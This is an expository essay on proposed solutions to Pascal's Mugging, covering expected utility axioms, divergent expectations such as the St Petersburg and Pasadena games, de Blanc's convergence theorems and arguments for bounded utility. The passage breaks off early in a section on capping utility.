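# Solutions to Pascal's Mugging: Bounded Utilities, Prior Penalties, Probability Discounting and Their Costs

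## Pascal's Mugging and the tests a solution must pass

Pascal's Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcomes are uncertain. An unarmed stranger asks for a small sum of money and, without evidence, promises an enormous benefit in return or threatens an enormous harm. The agent is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total, the stranger can name stakes large enough to make the agent pay. Most writers on the case find this result absurd, or at least troubling, but they disagree about which assumption to blame.

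### Bostrom's dialogue

The version best known among philosophers is Nick Bostrom's three-page dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for double its value tomorrow. Pascal declines, and declines again at ten times the value. He puts the chance that the man will keep his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the value. Pascal sensibly refuses this too, because he finds larger promises less believable. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks a stranger is far less likely to turn up with 20,000 livres than with 100.

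The mugger then claims magical powers, which let him offer happy days of life instead of money. He asks Pascal how probable it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he might make, however extravagant. Pascal answers 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. This answer is less safe than it sounds, because it fixes the probability before the mugger has named the size of the promise.

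The rest is arithmetic. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day, which the mugger calls 1 unit of utility. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99

Paying therefore leaves Pascal 99 units ahead in expectation, and he hands over the wallet.

Pascal's utility has no upper limit, each further happy day counts for as much as the last, and he discounts neither for delay nor for risk. On these assumptions, assigning a lower probability to the mugger's promise would not have saved him, because for any fixed probability p, a promise of more than 1/p days makes the deal favourable. Petra Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, that the same reasoning applies if utility has a limit but the limit is very high.

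### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, had posed and named the problem two years earlier in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). His mugger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside the simulated world in which we supposedly live to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for numbers too large to write with ordinary exponents. One arrow is exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the double arrow, so 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), which is a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high. Four arrows can be explained with a list that begins with 3 and in which every later entry is a tower of threes as tall as the entry before it. The second entry is 7,625,597,484,987 and the third is 3↑↑↑3. The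 entry at position 3↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑↑↑3, the number of people the mugger threatens to kill. The observable universe has too few atoms to write out even the third entry in decimal digits, but a very short computer program can define any of these numbers.

The shortness of that program is the source of the trouble, because of how Yudkowsky's imagined agent assigns probabilities. A prior is the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis before it sees the evidence in question. The agent sets its priors by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor: a hypothesis loses half its prior probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. Twenty extra bits cost it a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. Evidence can make up the loss. The measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it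 is false, and the agent updates by multiplying:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A hypothesis with a 20-bit penalty needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,048,576 to 1 to reach roughly even odds. This is less demanding than it sounds, as Yudkowsky (2013) observes in *Pascal's Muggle*. Anyone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the results correctly believes they got a sequence that had a prior probability of about one in a million.

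The penalty is strict by everyday standards, though evidence can still overcome it. It does little against the mugger, because one more arrow adds only a few bits to the program and divides the prior by a modest factor, while the number of lives grows by an incomparably larger one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. The problem arises even without a mugger, because when an agent adds up all hypotheses of this kind, the sum does not converge.

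Yudkowsky framed the case around a reasoning machine because a person can easily dismiss the mugger as a philosopher after quick money and walk on. A program would not do this unless someone had built in that response. If it calculated, its choice would depend on slight differences among the tiny probabilities of scenarios with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, and the fate of the actual Earth would hardly matter. Yudkowsky was confident that this was the wrong way to decide, but he could not say what rule he was using to judge it wrong. He wrote that he might have an answer if he could formalise that rule.

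Yudkowsky later objected that Bostrom's number was too small to pose the problem. He would readily give odds below 1 in 10¹⁸ that a random person has such powers, and a prior that shrinks exponentially with complexity can offset payoffs of that size. Overwhelming such a prior takes a number built by exponentiating at least twice, such as a googolplex, which is 10 raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰. The objection is fair about the number, but Bostrom's mugger can always raise his offer, and Pascal is trapped because he agrees to a single probability that covers every possible promise. Bostrom's version is therefore a problem about what an agent should answer when someone asks for its probabilities, while Yudkowsky's is a problem for a general rule for setting them.

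### Expected utility and its axioms

Both muggers exploit the same rule of choice. Call an option, described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, a prospect. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it, and the expected utility of a prospect X is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

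The rule is to choose the prospect with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it keeps you dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking the umbrella is the better choice. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If taking the umbrella is instead worth 4, and leaving it is worth 2 in rain and 8 in sunshine, the outcomes are ranked as before, but leaving it now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

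Those sizes come from preferences among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and who is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. On this reading, Pascal's remark that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000 means that he is indifferent between 1,000 extra happy days for certain and an even chance of 2,000 or none. Someone who would turn down that gamble need not accept the mugger's calculation.

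The strongest case for the rule rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They began with four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (otherwise Z).
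- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent whose preferences meet all four axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility for some utility function. Giving up the rule therefore means giving up at least one axiom, and defenders of the axioms argue that this exposes the agent to certain losses. Suppose an agent breaks transitivity by preferring B to A, C to B, and A to C. If it starts with A, a trader can swap A for B, swap B for C, and then charge a fee to swap C for A. The agent ends up with A again but has lost the fee. A money pump is a series of choices like this, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Kosonen reports that there are money-pump arguments for each of the four axioms.

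An older defence of maximising expected utility appeals to the long run: over many similar gambles, the average gain per gamble is very likely to be close to the expected gain. This works for casinos and insurers but gives Pascal no reason to pay. At odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, he would have to meet a mugger every night for about two thousand times the age of the universe to expect one success. Kosonen argues more generally that in such cases *refusing* to maximise expected utility is overwhelmingly likely to be the better policy, so the long-run argument, applied consistently, counts against maximising in the cases where the mugger relies on it.

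### Neither Pascal's wager nor ordinary risk

The historical Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that one should wager on God's existence because the prize is an eternity of happiness. In the reconstruction given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, salvation has infinite utility and every other outcome has some finite value. If p is the probability that God exists and f is the finite value of having wagered for a God who does not, the expected utility of the wager is

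∞ × p + f × (1 − p) = ∞

for any p above zero, while the expected utility of wagering against God is finite.

The infinite reward makes this argument powerful but also easy to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) points out that infinite value conflicts with the continuity axiom, because if salvation is infinitely good, no chance of it, however small, is worse than a pleasant finite life. Two options that each carry some chance of an infinite reward and none of an infinite loss also come out equal, even if one chance is far greater. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) lists this result among the failures of the theory. There are also many possible gods, including one who rewards only atheists, so a critic can plausibly argue that the infinite prospects cancel.

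None of these replies carries over directly. When Bostrom's Pascal raises doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that the offer involves none. Finite amounts differ in size, so rival possibilities cancel only if their probabilities and payoffs balance exactly. Continuity also holds, since for every prize the mugger could name, some probability is low enough that keeping the wallet is better. But the mugger names the prize after Pascal states his probability, and whatever that probability is, he can name a prize large enough to make paying better.

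A Pascal's mugging requires a very low probability as well as high stakes. Yudkowsky came to regret the name because people began to apply it to any high-stakes charitable appeal, whether or not the probability was low. Ordinary prudence often involves acting on fairly small probabilities. The EA Forum essay *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of airliners. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still train pilots for it repeatedly, and passengers are glad they do. The essay sets a cautious boundary at one in a million and argues that nobody should cite Pascal's mugging as an objection to acting on risks above it. Bostrom's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is ten orders of magnitude below that boundary.

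Expected utility is worth keeping because it handles these ordinary cases well. Suppose that wearing a seat belt saves the driver's life on one trip in ten million, and that the driver has forty years left to live. The belt then saves an average of about two minutes of life per trip, for two seconds' effort. Insurance loses money on average, since premiums exceed average payouts, but money matters more to people who have little of it. Suppose a household has $250,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fire that would leave it with $10,000, and its utility is the square root of its wealth. Its average loss is $240, but it benefits from full cover at any price up to about $400. Medical choices have the same form. In an example from *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), a doctor prescribes the drug with the highest expected utility given what the doctor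 now believes. A one-in-50,000 risk of a fatal reaction may be worth taking to cure pneumonia but not a cold, and a rule that weighs probability against severity gives both answers.

Each of these calculations multiplies a small probability by a large stake, as the mugger asks Pascal to do. A solution has to rule out the mugger's calculation without invalidating the others.

### Five tests

1. *The agent refuses the bare mugger*, meaning one who offers nothing but words. This requirement rests on a judgement about the case and not on a proof. Tarsney calls the preference for the long shot "at best rationally optional", and Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay. A critic can reject the judgement and hand over the money, but then owes an account of why the next mugger should not have the house.

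2. *Ordinary decisions come out as before.* The agent still buckles its seat belt, insures its house and trains its pilots. It is not enough to get the large risks right, since much of what people sensibly do about safety concerns chances of one in 100,000 or less.

3. *Strong evidence can still change the agent's mind.* A prior low enough to make every promise harmless may also be so low that nothing a human being could ever observe would raise it appreciably, even if the mugger tore open the sky. An agent with such a prior is safe from the mugger only because it cannot learn.

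4. *Nobody can exploit the agent by rewording the offer or by making a series of offers.* Rewording is the method of the mugger in Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023). Their Pascal learns from Bostrom's and refuses to name a single probability. He gives a formula instead, under which the chance of receiving x days of bliss is 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so that no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger replies that his boss will supply 2ˣ colleagues, each promising x days as well. Pascal gives that story odds of 1 in 10¹⁸, but a promise of 100 days is now worth more than 100,000 days in expectation. A series of offers can do as much damage. Kosonen imagines Satan visiting Earth every fifty years to toss a coin: heads brings a vast number of happy planets, tails brings fifty years of torture for everyone. The chance that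 heads ever comes up in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex. An expected-utility maximiser with unbounded utility accepts every time, and almost certainly condemns the Earth to a billion years of torment. This is not strictly a money pump, because the loss is not quite certain, but few people would find much comfort in the difference.

5. *The solution names the formal premise it changes and gives a reason for the change beyond the wish to refuse.* Expected utility theory has three parts that a solution could alter: the utilities, the probabilities, and the rule that combines them. Almost any alteration will defeat a given mugger if its author may choose it afterwards. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal rescues himself from the boss by switching to a formula that shrinks exponentially, and then admits, when the mugger presses him, that he has no idea what the formula should be apart from his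 wish to keep the wallet. Yudkowsky raised the same worry about his own first suggestion, which was to lower the probability of any hypothesis that would take a great deal of computation to run. He called it a hack that solves the problem, and then asked whether it was true. Taken seriously, it would also count in favour of the view that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing than a universe.

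## Why the expected-utility sum fails to converge

An agent that ignored every stranger who made enormous promises would still face the problem, because its own hypotheses already include the same stakes. In some of them, 3↑↑↑↑3 lives depend on its paying five dollars, in others on its keeping the money, and in others on whether it sneezes. The mugger's speech can only change the probabilities of these hypotheses. The agent can't compare two options by expected utility unless the probability-weighted sum of utilities over all its hypotheses converges for each option.

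An infinite sum converges if its running totals settle on one finite number. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … converges to 1 because its totals (0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on) get as close to 1 as you like and stay that close. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … diverges because its totals grow past every number. The sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … also diverges, because its totals alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A sum can converge only if its terms shrink towards zero. If infinitely many terms have size 1 or more, whether positive or negative, the running total keeps jumping by at least 1 and never settles. But shrinking terms don't guarantee convergence. The totals of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … also grow past every number, though very slowly.

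### The St Petersburg gamble

The oldest example of a divergent expectation is three centuries old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, using a die, and Gabriel Cramér simplified it to a coin in 1728. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins a prize worth 2ⁿ units of utility. The expected utility is

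(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The player has a 3/4 chance of winning 4 units or less, yet the expected utility is infinite. Every prize is finite, so we cannot dismiss the gamble by denying that anything has infinite value, as we might with Pascal's wager.

Cramér's game paid in coins, and he replied that money matters less the more of it one has. If the utility of money is its square root, his version of the game (which pays 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on) is worth only about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, reached a similar solution in 1738 using a logarithm instead of the square root. Both solutions make the sum finite for the original prizes, but larger prizes can make it infinite again. An agent whose utility is the square root of its money gets 2ⁿ units of utility from 4ⁿ coins, so a game that pays 4ⁿ coins has infinite expected utility for that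 agent. Large enough prizes have the same effect for any utility function that has no upper bound.

Another reply, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that anyone who offers such a game is a liar, since no bank is large enough to fund it. He may well be right, but his reply avoids the problem only if the agent is certain of it. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson point out that the paradox is contagious. If the agent gives the offer one chance in a trillion of being genuine, the expected utility of accepting is a trillionth of infinity, which is still infinite. The same holds for any act that might lead to such a game, however unlikely that is. If every available act might do so, they all have infinite expected utility and the agent has no basis for choosing among them.

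For someone who values each extra dollar equally, the gamble is also better than any prize it could pay. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) imagine such a person, Lin, playing a game that pays 2ⁿ dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. A shortened game that pays nothing if heads has not appeared by toss N has an expected value of exactly N dollars. The full game pays at least as much in every case and more in some, so it is worth more than N dollars to her, however large N is. No finite price for the game is therefore fair. An infinite price would not be fair either, because if Lin already owned something better than any sum of money, she would be foolish to swap it for a game that is certain to pay a finite sum.

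An agent who values a St Petersburg gamble above any finite sum can make choices that predictably lose money. Suppose Lin holds ticket A for one such gamble. A stranger offers to swap it for ticket B, for an identical gamble on a different coin, and to add $100. The journey to make the swap costs $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B's first heads came on the fourth toss, so it pays $16. She values the unresolved ticket A at more than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused the swap whatever B paid, because every possible payout is finite. She could therefore have known before she left that she would do worse than by staying at home.

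Lin can lose money even if she foresees the trade. In a variant of the story, the stranger comes to her house, tells her what A paid, and offers B in exchange for A plus $100. Lin can predict that she will accept the offer no matter what she hears, but before the visit she considers it a bad trade. She will therefore pay $50 to prevent the visit, although she could have listened and declined.

### A sum that depends on its order

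The St Petersburg sum at least goes in one direction. In a game that Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations* (2004), named the Pasadena game, rewards alternate with penalties. Again someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the number of tosses n is odd, the player wins 2ⁿ/n; if n is even, the player pays 2ⁿ/n. Since the probability of each outcome is 1/2ⁿ, the expected utility is

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

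In this order the sum converges to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Now take the same terms but follow each positive one with two negative ones:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − …

Combining each positive term with the negative term just after it gives 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original sum, or about 0.35, even though only the order of the terms has changed.

Reordering the terms can give any total, because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. For a total of 345, the order starts with positive terms until the sum passes 345, then takes negative terms until it falls below, and keeps alternating. The overshoot shrinks as the terms do, so the sum converges to 345. Reordering cannot change the total when the absolute values of the terms have a finite sum.

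Nover and Hájek argue against using the natural order of the tosses to fix the order of the sum. Suppose the organisers write each possible result and its payoff on a separate card, drop the pack, and pick it up in a different order. The game is plainly the same. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2007) argues instead that decision theory is rightly sensitive to order. Even if that is correct about coins, it gives little help with the agent's hypotheses, which are rival descriptions of one world and don't occur in sequence. The agent could rank them by the length of the programs that express them, but the ranking changes with the programming language.

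A companion game, Altadena, adds one dollar to every payoff in Pasadena. It is better however the coin falls, but expected utility cannot rank it higher because neither game has an expected utility. Mark Colyvan proposes taking the difference between the two options in each state, weighting it by the probability of that state, and summing the results. Altadena then beats Pasadena by exactly 1. The method fails where the differences themselves diverge. Suppose one game offers a free St Petersburg ticket if the first heads comes on toss two, and another offers it if the first heads comes on toss three. The first game is clearly better, since the ticket is twice as likely, but the sum of differences is undefined because it includes both plus infinity and minus infinity.

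### De Blanc's theorem

Even a sensible prior may not give these games little enough weight for an agent's expected-utility sums to converge. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc proved that the sums fail to converge for a large class of agents.

In his model, the world is an unknown function that takes a whole number, which can stand for an action, and returns another whole number, the result. The agent has tried finitely many actions and remembers the results. Its hypotheses include every computable function that fits them. A function is computable here if some program calculates it and gives an answer for every input. We can number all possible programs 0, 1, 2 and so on.

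The theorem's one condition on the prior is that it has a computable floor, meaning a computable function that takes a program's number and returns a positive probability no higher than the agent's prior for the corresponding hypothesis. The prior itself need not be computable. The complexity penalty meets the condition because a hypothesis with a program L bits long has a prior of at least about 2⁻ᴸ, and L can be computed by counting the bits. A prior that falls in proportion to the payoff under a hypothesis has no computable floor, so the theorem does not apply to the leverage penalty, which a later section covers.

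The condition on utility is that its absolute value is at least as great as that of some unbounded computable function. Any unbounded computable utility function meets this condition.

Now choose an action k that the agent has not yet tried. Its expected utility is

EU(k) = Σ p(f) × U(f(k)), summed over the hypotheses f

where p(f) is the prior of f and U(f(k)) is the utility of the result that f predicts. De Blanc shows that infinitely many terms of this sum have size 1 or more.

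Let B(x) be the largest number that any of the programs from 0 to x returns when given k as input, ignoring programs that never halt. B is related to the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure the most a program of a given size can do before it halts. B grows so fast that, for every computable function f, B(x) is greater than f(x) for infinitely many values of x.

Suppose, for contradiction, that B exceeded some computable function f only finitely often. Adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, we can write a program that finds its own number, m, and returns F(m) whatever the input. B(m) is the largest answer given by any program numbered from 0 to m, which includes this one, so B(m) is at least F(m). This contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

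*Hypotheses with matching payoffs.* For any program n, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis G(n) that reproduces everything the agent has observed so far. For any untried action k, G(n) runs program n on input k, then searches the possible results until it finds one whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the program's output. If program n returns a billion, G(n) gives action k a utility of at least a billion or at most minus a billion. For each j, applying this construction to the program that sets the record B(j) produces a hypothesis that gives action k a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value.

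*The comparison.* The step from n to G(n) is mechanical, so the floor under the prior of G(n) is computable too. Let q(j) be 1 divided by the lowest floor among G(0), …, G(j), rounded up. A payoff of size q(j) is enough to make up for the improbability of any hypothesis in that group. Since q is computable, B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. In each of those cases

size of the utility ≥ B(j) ≥ q(j) ≥ 1 / prior

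and therefore prior × size of the utility ≥ 1. Because B grows without limit, these cases involve infinitely many different hypotheses. The sum contains infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, and it cannot converge.

Under the complexity penalty, this generalizes the mugger's move of adding an extra arrow. A harsher penalty would not help. If the prior shrank like 1/(3↑↑↑L) instead of 2⁻ᴸ, it would still have a computable lower bound, and B would still grow faster than that bound shrinks.

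This result is worse than the one in Yudkowsky's mugging, because an agent that pays the mugger can still rank its options, however foolishly, while de Blanc's agent cannot rank them at all, since the expected utility of every untried action is undefined. More evidence does not help, because the construction builds hypotheses to fit whatever the agent has seen. Colyvan's method does not help either, because one can similarly build hypotheses that give action k an enormous payoff and its rival a fixed, modest one, so the sum of differences also diverges.

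If utilities are bounded, the expected-utility sum converges regardless of the order of its terms. When no utility exceeds M in absolute value, the absolute values of the terms add up to at most M, because the probabilities add up to 1. De Blanc can therefore state that, for computable utility functions, expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

### Agents that act and observe over time

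De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the theorem about a single unknown function to an agent that acts, receives a perception, and repeats this indefinitely. Each hypothesis is now an environment, a rule that produces the next perception from all the agent's actions so far. The agent compares policies for choosing actions, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions. Like Solomonoff's, the prior gives every computable environment a positive probability with a computable lower bound.

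The proof has the same structure. De Blanc constructs environments that agree with the past and then give the agent a fixed series of perceptions with a guaranteed high utility, whatever it does. Each environment assigns probability 1 to everything the agent has observed so far, so updating on those observations cannot lower the environment's probability. He concludes that if utility has no upper limit, and a program can confirm this by examining finite stretches of experience, every policy's expected utility is either undefined or plus infinity. If utility has no lower limit in the same sense, every policy's expected utility is either undefined or minus infinity. If both limits are missing, it is undefined.

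De Blanc then lists four ways out.

The first is a utility function that does not depend only on perceptions. De Blanc calls the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions the most questionable in the paper, since it resembles supposing that people care about their experience of their families and not about their families. Without this assumption the theorem no longer applies, but that does not guarantee that the sums converge, and de Blanc thinks the proof may extend to some of these other functions.

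Another is an uncomputable utility function. His example sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions equal to its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. Complexity has no upper limit, but a payoff of about L units requires a program of about L bits, and the prior of 2⁻ᴸ shrinks much faster than the payoff grows. The example proves that unbounded utility and convergence are compatible. But it is hard to see why anyone would have such a utility function, and a program can compute the utility function of someone who values each life or happy day equally.

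The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses by leaving out some computable environments. It would then need a reason to give them a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence could raise. The last option is to bound the utility function. De Blanc says this may be the simplest approach, and it is the only one of the four that guarantees convergence on its own.

### Do the axioms already require a bound?

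De Blanc's theorem depends on a particular kind of prior. A separate argument for bounded utility starts from the axioms of rational preference, with no assumption about computability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, in its basic form, covers prospects with finitely many outcomes, and for these an unbounded utility function satisfies every axiom. Unbounded utility conflicts with the axioms when they are extended to prospects with infinitely many outcomes.

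If utility is unbounded, outcomes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on can be combined into a St Petersburg gamble, S. Under the continuity axiom, if S is better than some good outcome and that outcome is better than a bad one, then a small enough positive chance of S, with the bad outcome otherwise, must be worse than the good outcome. But no positive chance is small enough, because the same chance of a version of S cut off after enough rounds is already better than the good outcome, and the full S is better still.

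An infinite version of the independence axiom leads to a contradiction even more quickly. The ordinary axiom implies that replacing part of a prospect with something better improves the whole. Russell and Isaacs extend this to infinitely many replacements at once, in a principle they call Countable Independence. Suppose we replace each prize in the gamble S with a fresh ticket for S. Lin prefers a ticket to any prize, so every replacement is an improvement, and Countable Independence implies that the new prospect is better than S. But the new prospect gives a 1/2 chance of a ticket, a 1/4 chance, a 1/8 chance, and so on. These add up to a certain ticket for S, so S would have to be better than itself.

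Russell and Isaacs support the extended axiom with the story of Lin's journey. The usual argument for independence is that agents who violate it choose plans they can see are inferior, or pay to avoid free information. Lin does both, and for the same reason. Anyone who accepts this argument for questions with finitely many answers should find it about as strong for questions with infinitely many.

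An agent can satisfy Countable Independence without ranking everything on a single bounded scale. For example, it could care first about its chance of visiting the aquarium and use its chance of visiting the park only to break ties. The aquarium is then infinitely better than the park, yet no St Petersburg gamble arises. The axiom excludes an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before. A mugger needs a series of this kind, so the exception does not help someone who places no upper limit on the value of saving more lives.

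Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, reaches a contradiction from less. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, does not assume that the agent has a utility function, that it can compare every pair of prospects, or even that its preferences are transitive. He assumes that it never prefers A to B and also B to A. He also assumes a baseline X₀ and a series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each more than twice as good as the last, in the sense that the agent would give up one for an even chance of the next (otherwise the baseline). The final assumption, dominance, is that improving every part of a mixture improves the mixture. Now consider

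X∞ = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + (1/16)X₄ + …

We can replace each outcome Xₙ in the prospect with an even chance of X₀ or Xₙ₊₁, so that X₀ becomes an even chance of X₀ or X₁, X₁ becomes an even chance of X₀ or X₂, and so on. Every replacement is an improvement, yet the resulting prospect is the same as the original, because the probabilities again add up to ½ for X₀, ¼ for X₁, ⅛ for X₂ and so on.

A defender of unbounded utility might give up dominance for infinite mixtures and treat all infinitely good prospects as equal or incomparable. Christiano's stronger result closes off much of this retreat for anyone who thinks that outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Suppose the payoffs are 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. The terms of the expected-utility sum are

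1/2, −3/4, 9/8, −27/16, 81/32, …

If we group the terms in pairs from the start, every pair is negative (−1/4, −9/16 and so on), so the prospect is a mixture of gambles that are each worse than nothing. If we instead set the first term aside and pair the rest, the first term and every pair are positive (3/8, 27/32 and so on for the pairs), so the same prospect is also a mixture of gambles that are each better than nothing. This leads to a contradiction given only a weak form of dominance, under which a mixture of things better than X cannot be worse than X.

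Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utilities. For someone unwilling to do that, he thinks the best option may be to stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty, because an agent that violates even weak dominance is hardly using probabilities to make decisions. He later wrote that he could at least imagine violating weak dominance.

The replies to his post mostly questioned a different premise, used in both proofs, that the agent must have preferences about every infinite mixture of prospects. Several commenters suggested that unbounded utilities are harmless if extreme outcomes are improbable enough for every prospect's sum to converge, and that the agent need only compare finite mixtures of such prospects. One proposed allowing only prospects with finitely many outcomes. Christiano answered with the example of parents deciding how to raise a child. If the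 child may later face infinitely many different decisions, the parents' decision has infinitely many possible outcomes.

Mathematicians had worked out the restricted approach long before. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gave axioms for a set of gambles that all have finite expected utility. The set can include gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and utility need not be bounded. Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) did something similar for Leonard Savage's axioms. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane note that Savage's original theory requires bounded utility. Wakker's version covers distributions such as the normal, which extends to infinity in both directions but has a finite average.

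The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* argues that if small changes to Savage's axioms remove the bound on utility, the axioms are only a weak reason to believe in one. It compares utility to integration, where mathematicians accept that some functions have no integral without concluding that the real numbers are bounded. A critic in the comments objected that excluding troublesome gambles is like claiming that a voting system satisfies all of Kenneth Arrow's conditions by not applying it to elections in which it would break one. People do give such gambles some probability, and they have preferences about them. The author replied that no set of preferences can cover everything and still obey all the reasonable-sounding rules.

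On the axioms alone, the author has the stronger argument. Bounded utility follows only if the agent must rank every conceivable prospect, which is a strong demand. But de Blanc's agent cannot avoid the problem by ranking fewer prospects, because its prior turns every action into a gamble without a finite expectation. One of the replies to Christiano illustrates this with a short program that plays a St Petersburg game. The program picks a level of utility at random, with the right probabilities, and then searches for an outcome at least that good. A prior based on program length has to give that program a substantial probability. The agent would need a different prior before it could use Fishburn's or Wakker's axioms.

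### What a fix can change

The arguments so far need several premises together, and a solution can reject any of them.

- *The utilities.* A ceiling and a floor make every sum converge. De Blanc's uncomputable function also belongs here.
- *The priors.* Probability has to fall as the promised payoff rises. De Blanc's theorem rules out every prior with a computable floor, so penalising complexity more heavily is not enough.
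- *The set of hypotheses.* The agent can give some computable hypotheses a probability of zero, at the price of never being able to learn that one of them is true.
- *The choice rule.* The agent can stop ranking options by the full expected-utility sum, for example by ignoring very small probabilities. It can also keep unbounded utility and look for principles that rank prospects whose expected utility is undefined. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, studies one such set, under which the ranking stays the same if every outcome improves by the same amount and reverses if good and bad change places.

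Beckstead and Thomas find in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that similar problems arise well beyond expected utility theory, so changing the decision rule does not automatically help.

Making the expected-utility sum converge is not enough to make an agent refuse the mugger. Bostrom's Pascal has no convergence problem, because his calculation involves only one finite prize. If his utility were capped at 10³⁰ happy days, all his sums would converge, but maximizing expected utility would still require him to hand over the wallet. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's dialogue by adding a friend who urges Pascal to allow for his own errors in estimating such small probabilities. They calculate that this allowance changes how large a promise must be before Pascal should accept it, but that some finite promise is always large enough.

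## Putting a ceiling on utility

A ceiling on utility, with a floor to match, makes every expected-utility sum converge. Whether it also saves Pascal's wallet depends on how high the ceiling is. Let the agent's present position count as zero, and let B be the most utility it could gain from there. If paying the mugger costs 1 unit and the mugger keeps his word with probability p, the expected gain from paying is at most

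p × B − 1

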